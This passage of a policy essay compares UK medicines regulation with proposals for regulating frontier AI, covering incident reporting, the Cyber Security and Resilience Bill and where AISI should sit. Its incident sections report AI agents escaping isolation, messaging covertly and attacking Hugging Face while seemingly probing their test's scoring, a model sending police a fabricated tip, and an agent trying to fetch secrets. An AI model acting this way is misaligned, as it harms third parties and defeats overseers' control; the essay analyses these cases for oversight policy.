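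The database of implants was supposed to cover that gap. The government set aside more than £11 million in 2021–22 for the database and other work on device safety, and planned to have regulations in force in 2022. NHS England has since pursued the idea through its Outcomes and Registries Programme, which brings together registries for different kinds of surgery. A registry records every patient who receives a device, so it can show what proportion need another operation, even if nobody submits a Yellow Card report.

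### The Patient Safety Commissioner and redress

Henrietta Hughes, a GP, became England's first Patient Safety Commissioner in September 2022. In 2021 ministers rejected compensation for people harmed by valproate and mesh, but they later asked her to set out the options for it. *The Hughes Report* recommended compensation in February 2024.

Patient Safety Learning's *Patient Safety Commissioner pushes government on valproate redress* describes a proposed two-stage scheme. A patient harmed by valproate might first receive £100,000, then a larger payment based on individual needs. Ministers had left hormone pregnancy tests out of the commissioner's remit. Patient Safety Learning's *A year on from the Hughes Report* (2025) argues that families affected by those tests should receive redress too. In it, the charity's chief executive, Helen Hughes, calls the lack of any response after a year unacceptable.

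Two years later, MPs debated the delay, and one complained that there was "no date, no framework and no mechanism for justice", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In March 2026 the commissioner asked the health secretary for a timetable and for interim help for families in hardship. The health secretary replied on 31 March that he would make progress on a decision within this Parliament, according to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Secretary of State and Social Care reaffirms commitment to respond* (2026). This Parliament can last until summer 2029.

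Hughes then formally requested details of the government's discussions and plans, with a deadline of 16 July (parliamentary question in Lewis, 2026, *Health and Social Care*). On 13 July she published an annual report that described a "stark lack of government response" (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026, *‘Stark lack of government response’ on valproate redress, patient safety commissioner says*). In November she told a conference that she was still waiting for a response (Bone, 2026, *Patient safety commissioner still waiting for response on valproate redress, conference hears*).

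That month the health ministers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland complained in a joint letter to the UK government that it had neither decided on compensation nor given families a date for a decision, according to Nation.Cymru's *Wales presses UK Government for decision on compensation for valproate victims*. So by the end of 2026, more than six years after the Cumberlege review, the government had paid nothing under either scheme.

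The commissioner has kept the issue in front of MPs and the press, which the families had struggled to do alone. But she can't make ministers spend money. The panel had wanted someone who could criticise the MHRA from outside, and her position may become less separate from the agency. In July 2025 Penny Dash, whom the government had asked to review patient safety bodies, recommended that the MHRA take over as the commissioner's host organisation.

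### Who has to report harm from AI

A model's developer, a user or the operator of an attacked computer system might be the first to notice harm the model has done, and British law treats each of them differently.

Developers have no general duty to tell a British authority about a dangerous incident. But California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. American companies therefore already need the staff and procedures for such reports.

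Users can complain to the developer or the police, but there is no equivalent of the Yellow Card scheme for AI. Operators have the strictest reporting duties. A hospital trust or power company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of a serious disruption to its computer systems, and any organisation that suffers a serious leak of personal data has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator. But neither has to find out whether an AI model was responsible.

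### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

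METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test would score them. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
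| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI learned of the problem a week after the attack ended. Monitoring a model continuously, as regulators hope to do with medical AI, helps only if someone examines the records in time.

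OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack. That would be respectable for a medicine, since a drug company has 15 days to report a serious reaction after it learns of one, but it is slow for software that can finish an attack in three days.

Other incidents took far longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists several:

- OpenAI told Australia about a breach of a government health portal 84 days after it happened.
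- An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia, and nobody detected it for 72 days.
- Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

The article, by an executive at a security company, counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. It estimates the true number at more than 80. The executive's company could profit from alarm, but the developers themselves disclosed most of these delays.

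The victim of an attack cannot always tell who carried it out. In May 2026 someone flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of malicious packages. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the packages to OpenAI's agents, partly because some had "oai" in their names, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Without those names, the library's managers might have blamed ordinary criminals.

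### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government plans to add AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the Bill would bring data centres and IT providers into those rules, require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and raise the penalties for failing to report them. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) says some technology providers would also have to warn their customers.

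On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Bill would help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers". Even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims, the companies that run essential services.

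A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government said regulations and consultation with industry would follow. Interpretations of the clause differ widely. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that ministers could use it to inspect foreign developers, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. The clause would apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model and the government treated the developer as a critical supplier.

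In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller considers the measure much weaker. The clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example, he said he might have to write to her. Miller runs technology at a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in tougher rules, but his account suggests that ministers had not settled what the clause would cover.

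The amendment partly addresses Polo's criticism by creating a new power over AI incidents. It does not meet her main objection, because a power to ask questions after an incident is much weaker than a duty on OpenAI to report one as soon as it knows. At the start of December, the Bill had not become law and it was still undecided whether regulations would add such a duty.

Near misses are the biggest omission. At Miller's own company, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the defences stopped it. Under the Bill, he writes, companies would report such a case voluntarily, if at all. Near misses offer a chance to learn about a danger before anyone is hurt. A testing agency could ask for them on a confidential form, much as the Yellow Card scheme accepts suspicions without proof, and promise not to penalise a company for what it admits.

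The MHRA receives the reports, judges them and can restrict the product. Under the Bill, an operator would report to its own sector's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, while the specialists who test models work at AISI. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments that would give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, according to Mondaq. The government rejected the proposal for a single regulator. AISI could miss a pattern across hospitals, banks and power companies unless the law requires the other bodies to pass it their reports.

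AISI would have one advantage over the MHRA when investigating a report. A doctor cannot usually give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but testers can give a model the same task hundreds of times. To recreate the conditions, they would need the developer's records and the right to demand them.

### A patient voice for people who never used the model

Valproate harmed children who had not chosen to take it, just as the police in Philadelphia had not chosen the model that misled them. The children's mothers spoke for them, and each mother knew what she had taken or could try to find out from her doctor. But someone who loses their savings to an AI-run fraud may never learn that a model was involved.

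The closer equivalent to a patient group would therefore be a panel of people who deal with the harm a model causes, rather than people who use it. It could include hospital IT managers, volunteers who maintain public software, police fraud teams and charities that help victims of scams. An agency could consult them before deciding how much evidence justified restricting a model, and publish how their views affected the decision, as the Cumberlege panel wanted the MHRA to do.

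People should also be able to report harm when they cannot name the product. A victim could describe what happened and send the computer logs, and the agency could ask developers to search their records for a match. Developers could make this easier by giving each agent an identifier that outside systems can read. Once the agency knew which model was involved, it could compare reports about it with reports about other models, as the MHRA does with medicines. Here too, it would have to allow for publicity increasing the number of reports. Reports of AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November exceeded the total for the previous six months, and part of that rise may come from people looking harder.

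A commissioner for people harmed by AI could press the agency when it was slow, but Hughes's experience suggests that ministers would need a legal duty to respond. An Act could require them to reply to the commissioner's reports within, say, six months and to give reasons for refusing compensation.

Compensation for harm caused by AI would be harder to arrange than compensation for valproate. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose contract makes the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A victim who had not signed such a contract would still have to work out whether to sue the developer or the customer, and might have to sue in an American court. To make this easier for victims, Parliament could require developers to pay into a fund as a condition of selling in Britain, and decide who qualifies before the first large claim.

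## Independence from industry and ministers, and where a frontier testing body would sit

An agency that can keep a product off the market needs some independence from the companies that make it and from ministers who may want it sold. The MHRA's critics say it is too close to both. Most of their evidence concerns the agency's staff, language and priorities. Clear cases of pressure changing its decision on a particular product are hard to find.

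### Staff, advice and the "enabler" speech

Of the MHRA's last four permanent chief executives, only Ian Hudson came from the drug industry. He worked for SmithKline Beecham before joining the medicines regulator in 2001 as head of licensing, and he ran the MHRA from 2013 to 2019. The others were an academic doctor, a career regulator (June Raine) and an NHS manager (Lawrence Tallon). The agency told the Cumberlege panel that it keeps recruits off their former employer's products for at least two years. That is easy for an assessor, whose files can go to a colleague, but a head of licensing who stands aside from a very large company's products has to give up part of the job.

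Hudson's old company had become part of GlaxoSmithKline, and in 2003 the agency opened a criminal investigation into whether the company had withheld the results of trials of the antidepressant Seroxat in children. The case ended in 2008 without a prosecution because the law on what companies had to report was too unclear. Kent Woods, then the agency's chief executive, said publicly that the company should have reported the results sooner, and the government tightened the rules. An agency controlled by the industry would be unlikely to spend more than four years investigating one of Britain's biggest drug companies, though the company escaped any penalty.

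Companies also pay the MHRA for advice on what evidence it will want. Since 2021, through the Innovative Licensing and Access Pathway, its staff have worked with companies, NICE and other health bodies to plan the development of promising products. The advice doesn't bind the agency, but an official who has helped to design a trial will find it awkward to call the design inadequate when the results arrive.

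In a talk in Oxford in March 2022, Raine, then the MHRA's chief executive, said the pandemic had helped to turn the regulator from a watchdog into an enabler. Critics often quote the remark, and a group of MPs and peers critical of pandemic policy later cited it when they accused the agency of putting patients at risk. The agency usually replies to such criticism that patient safety is its top priority.

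Raine's word reflected agency policy, since the corporate plan for 2023–26 also promised to "enable" access to safe and effective products. That can be a good aim. Delay harms patients who have no treatment, and a regulator helps them more by answering questions early than by waiting for mistakes. The better criticism is that most of the performance figures the agency publishes measure how fast it handles companies' applications. The Cumberlege panel wanted similar figures for how fast it responds to harm.

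AISI recruits more heavily from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its former chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, its chair, had invested in AI companies, and when he was appointed in 2023 he agreed to give up his holdings in those building foundation models.

The MHRA's safeguards would be hard to apply to AI testing. AI laboratories pay staff partly in shares, which a recruit may be unable to sell at short notice. There are also only about six developers. A former OpenAI employee barred from testing its models for two years would miss a large part of the work, and the remaining testers would know the company's systems less well. An agency could compromise by letting such recruits help to design the tests but not judge the results.

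### Growth and political pressure

Ministers can push the MHRA towards economic growth without intervening in its licensing decisions. Since 2017 the law has required many regulators, including the MHRA, to have regard to the desirability of promoting growth. At the end of 2024 Keir Starmer's government asked leading regulators for ideas to help the economy. A month later ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, because they wanted more focus on growth. They were able to do this even though the authority is legally separate from any minister's department.

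The MHRA's plans for 2025–26 followed the same line. The changes it has promised or made include quicker clinical trials, joint decisions with NICE and indefinite recognition of European CE marks. The government's Life Sciences Sector Plan of July 2025 relied on faster regulation to help make Britain the leading life sciences economy in Europe by 2030. None of this lowers the standard a medicine has to meet, but it affects how the agency's staff spend their time, and it led to a reversal on devices. The government had planned to require manufacturers to obtain a British mark, postponed the deadline several times as industry objected, and then proposed to go on accepting the European one.

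The planned Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill will add to the pressure. In July 2026 Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs he expected regulators to use the bill's sandbox provisions heavily for AI, and gave clinical trials as an example, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

The MHRA's record on particular products is better. Ministers planned to let pupils who had been near someone with Covid-19 stay in school if they tested negative on a rapid test each day. The MHRA had authorised the tests for finding infected people, and in January 2021 it told the government that the authorisation did not cover using a negative result in place of isolation. The government paused the plan that month. A trial in about 200 schools later found that daily testing controlled infection about as well as isolation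 did.

The health department was on both sides of that dispute. It had bought the tests and was the legal manufacturer of the home-testing kit, so the agency was judging its own department's product. In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Americans to stop using the same brand of test. The MHRA reviewed the test and let the department carry on. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency had independently disagreed with the FDA or was favouring its own department.

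The PATHWAYS trial of puberty blockers is harder to interpret. The MHRA authorised it in late 2025, while campaigners and some MPs were demanding that ministers stop it. In February 2026 the agency wrote to the sponsor, King's College London, raising new concerns about long-term biological harm and suggesting a minimum age of 14. The health department paused the trial, and by July the agency and the sponsor had agreed stronger safeguards. The agency gave scientific reasons, and assessors ought to change their minds if they find a problem they had missed. But the letter followed months of political argument, so its critics could suspect that politics had influenced the agency.

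Foreign pressure has had less effect. When Donald Trump linked paracetamol in pregnancy to autism in September 2025, the MHRA promptly said there was no evidence that it causes autism in children. British ministers agreed, so the agency could easily hold firm. The school tests are better evidence of independence, because in that case the agency prevailed over its own department.

### What the host department wants

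A regulator inside a department is exposed to the department's other aims. The health department has to pay for medicines, on which the NHS in England spends about £20 billion a year, so it wants them cheap. It answers for patients harmed by medicines and for patients waiting for them, so it wants medicines to be both safe and available early. It also promotes the industry, through an Office for Life Sciences that it has shared with the business or science department. In 2005 the Commons Health Committee recommended that the trade department take over promoting the industry, but ministers left that role with the health department.

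The health department is responsible for both patients and the drug industry, and the conflict between these aims gives the MHRA some protection. If officials approve a dangerous drug, the NHS treats the victims and the health secretary has to explain the approval to MPs, so the department's ministers cannot think only about sales.

The mix also gives foreign governments something to bargain over. In December 2025 ministers agreed with the United States to raise the cost NICE will accept for a year of healthy life from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, in a deal that spared British medicines from American tariffs. Ministers negotiated over NICE's rules even though it has its own legal personality. They have not traded away any MHRA safety decision, but a testing body for American AI models would be an obvious subject for similar negotiations.

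A department that promotes AI would have a simpler and worse conflict of interest. AISI spent its early years in one, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. In February 2025 the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement on using AI for economic growth with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tested. In a debate on AI safety that December, a minister discussed almost £500 million for British AI companies and then a proposed "AI growth lab" before turning to safety (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

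Governments have previously made one body responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry, then separated the two roles. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. Japan's nuclear safety agency sat in the ministry that promoted nuclear energy until the government replaced it after the Fukushima accident. In Britain, the agriculture ministry represented farmers' interests and regulated food safety during the BSE crisis, and the government then moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency.

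Promoters of AI have some reason to want strict testing. The Commons business committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* that firms will adopt AI faster if they trust the safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee puts the possible gain from AI at up to £400 billion after ten years and sees testing expertise as an export. But the benefits of trust arrive slowly, so ministers may still favour projects they can announce sooner, such as a new data centre.

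The Cabinet Office, where AISI has been since July 2026, is more like the health department. It runs the government's use of AI, so faulty models would harm its own services. It is also close to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 29 November the institute wrote to him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The next day he read parts of the letter to MPs and published it. A team several layers down in another department would have struggled to get the same attention. 10 Downing Street has announced that Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

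But that attention depends on who is prime minister. Burnham told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A prime minister also has to manage relations with Washington and wants AI companies to invest. The weekend before he gave evidence, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety. If AISI were about to block one of their models, they could ask him to intervene, and the testers would work for his own department.

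A security department such as the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence would take the worst dangers seriously. AISI already works with both, and with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Security officials can handle secret intelligence about weapons and protect unreleased models from theft by spies.

Security agencies can also use the flaws they find. GCHQ has a published process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw for its own operations. A security department would face a similar conflict over a model that is very good at breaking into computers, because one part of the department would have to defend against it while another could use it. Freedom of information law doesn't cover GCHQ, so the public would learn little about how it resolved the conflict. A security minister would also have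 little interest in a model that damages children's mental health. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cautioned against defining the AI Safety Institute's role in national security terms alone.

Parliament could avoid the choice by creating a non-ministerial department, as it did with the Food Standards Agency. The agency has no minister in charge and has a statutory right to publish its advice, so it can disagree with the government in public. Even so, ministers took nutrition policy in England away from it in 2010.

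Independence from ministers can also make a testing body less accountable to MPs, unless MPs can question it directly. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that the institute had not confirmed a meeting the committee had requested in July, almost two months earlier. AISI was inside a government department throughout, so closeness to ministers had not made it more responsive to Parliament.

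### Four designs

ControlAI proposes making AISI the regulator under the licensing system described earlier. An AI Security Board would decide which capabilities and how much computing power require a licence, and could order shutdowns. A Scientific Advisory Group would advise it, much as the Commission on Human Medicines advises the MHRA.

The best argument for making the institute the regulator is that it already has the expertise, so nobody would have to spend years building a second team. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, argues that the institute is well placed to regulate because it knows the technology. The weakness of this arrangement is that the board would decide how much danger the country should accept, and many people would want to leave that choice to someone they can vote out.

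ControlAI has since drafted a bill that goes further by banning artificial superintelligence, defined partly by a system's ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent" the authorities responsible for the UK's security. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill in September 2026 (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which that month called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Such a regulator would combine still more functions in one body.

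In a 2024 paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed making AISI an independent technical body by law. AISI would develop ways to test models, promote common standards and support outside assessors, who would do much of the routine testing. The paper compared this role to that of the National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but does not enforce them.

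Their main argument concerns trust. Developers show AISI things they might hide from a regulator, and would stop being frank if a company could lose its licence over an embarrassing answer. The think tank also warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body, never got its promised independence and became less effective as a result. The think tank has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells computing power to AI developers. Readers may therefore discount its enthusiasm for light rules, but its argument about trust does not depend on its funding.

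The 2024 paper is out of date in one respect. It said that the models of the time posed limited risks and did not justify restrictions, and that a regulator might be needed later. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI told the prime minister in November 2026 that existing safety techniques "have significant limitations". A regulator may therefore be needed now.

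In a report published on 18 November 2026, the Commons business committee proposed that ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the evidence, and a new regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, and delay a release.

The division leaves the political choice to people who answer to Parliament. The committee wants the public to know who sets the limits and how to challenge them. In medicines, by contrast, officials weigh benefits against risks under a general legal test, and ministers almost never say how much risk is acceptable.

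The committee's plan would also reach models before they go on sale. AISI warned in its letter that companies use their strongest systems internally for months and may never release some of them, according to a summary in Russian by Inc. Russia (2026). An agency that checked only products for sale, as the MHRA mainly does, would never see the unreleased ones. But the new regulator could pause training only within its jurisdiction, and most training takes place abroad.

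**Voluntary testing with international rules.** The government's tone has changed more than the law has. In January 2025 it promised AISI a statutory footing. When an MP asked about statutory powers that July, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In a September 2026 letter, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" open.

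Soon afterwards Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was overstated, because a developer who copies material without permission is likely to face a civil claim, which is not the same as a ban on training.

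On 30 November Burnham told MPs that people must stay in control of AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He wanted developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check their work. He plans to seek agreement on these principles at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards, and the government will pass the cyber security bill. He announced no AI bill and no new powers for AISI.

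Narayan had given the best defence of this approach in July. He told the business committee that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States got models before release because of a statute, and that Britain was the only such country to get them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at all. Britain had won that access through skill, so any change should have to be shown to work better. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

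Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that even this access was limited. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that the models had gone untested and offered to send the evaluations, but he called the access "very tenuous". Britain's skill had earned it access, but two months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI, and the White House asked for British testers to wait.

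Embedding testers in the laboratories might produce better information, but it could also bring them too close to the companies they test. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. If the company controls what embedded testers can publish, they will lack the most important kind of independence. US nuclear inspectors based at a power station may stay no longer than seven years, partly so that they don't come to see its managers as colleagues. An AI agency would need a similar rule and the right to publish its findings.

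The designs compare with the MHRA as follows.

| Design | Who tests | Who sets the limit on risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MHRA, for medicines | Companies, with checks by the agency | Officials, under a general legal test | Officials, using ministers' powers |
| ControlAI | AISI | A board | AISI and the board |
| Tony Blair Institute | Mostly outside assessors, with AISI's methods | Departments, regulators and expert bodies | Possibly ministers, and perhaps a regulator later |
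| Commons business committee | Independent evaluators and AISI | Ministers | A new regulator |
| Government, end of 2026 | AISI, by agreement | Each developer | Each developer |

### Joining testing and decision

Of the four, only ControlAI would put scientific assessment and legal decision-making in one body, as the MHRA does. The advantage is that people who know the evidence are present when the decision is made. An MHRA assessor who doubts a result can question the company and then help write the recommendation. Testers know which of their findings are solid and which came from a rushed final week, like the interim results Maynard described. A separate regulator would rely on a written report and might miss the difference.

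Separation would also divide a small pool of experts between two bodies. A new regulator would need its own experts to understand the institute's findings, question them and defend a refusal in court, and it would probably recruit them from AISI. If something went wrong, each body could blame the other. They could also lose track of each other's decisions, as British officials did over hormone pregnancy tests.

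However, combining testing with regulation could discourage voluntary cooperation. British cyber security offers a precedent for separating them. The NCSC helps organisations that have been attacked but does not regulate them. In 2023 it agreed with the data protection regulator that it would not pass on what victims told it in confidence without asking them first. Without that assurance, victims might call a lawyer before calling the NCSC.

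Compulsory licensing has not stopped drug companies from being candid with the MHRA. They discuss their weak results with the agency before they apply, and pay for the meeting, although it can refuse them a licence. They do this because they need the licence and would rather hear about a problem early. Compulsion might stop AI developers from being candid, because they can do most of their business without Britain. A law could make an American company hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make its engineers explain where they would look for problems.

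In September, AISI lost early access to Anthropic's new model even though it had no regulatory powers, which weakens the argument for staying out of regulation.

Making one agency responsible for both licensing and safety monitoring also makes it slower to admit that it approved something dangerous. The MHRA puts the two in different groups, but this only partly solves the problem because one chief executive answers for both. A separate AI regulator would have the same problem with its own approvals, but AISI would not because it does not approve models.

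The risk of court-ordered disclosure is another reason to keep some testing away from legal decisions. In 2008, after the drug company Eisai challenged NICE's restrictions on its Alzheimer's drug, the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to give the company a fully working copy of the economic model behind its advice. A developer refused permission to release an AI model could use the same argument to ask for AISI's test questions, then train its next model to pass them. An Act could protect the most sensitive tests, but judges would still want the company to know enough to answer the case against it.

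On this evidence, the case for a combined body is stronger than most of the British proposals suggest, provided that Parliament makes testing compulsory and ministers set the limits on risk. While AISI still depends on invitations from American companies, the case for separation is stronger, because AISI could lose their cooperation and has no power to compel it.

If Parliament separates the regulator from AISI, the handover between them will need firm rules, because developers can release new models only weeks apart. The regulator's staff should be able to sit in on AISI's tests, and the Act should set deadlines, in days, for AISI to report and the regulator to respond.
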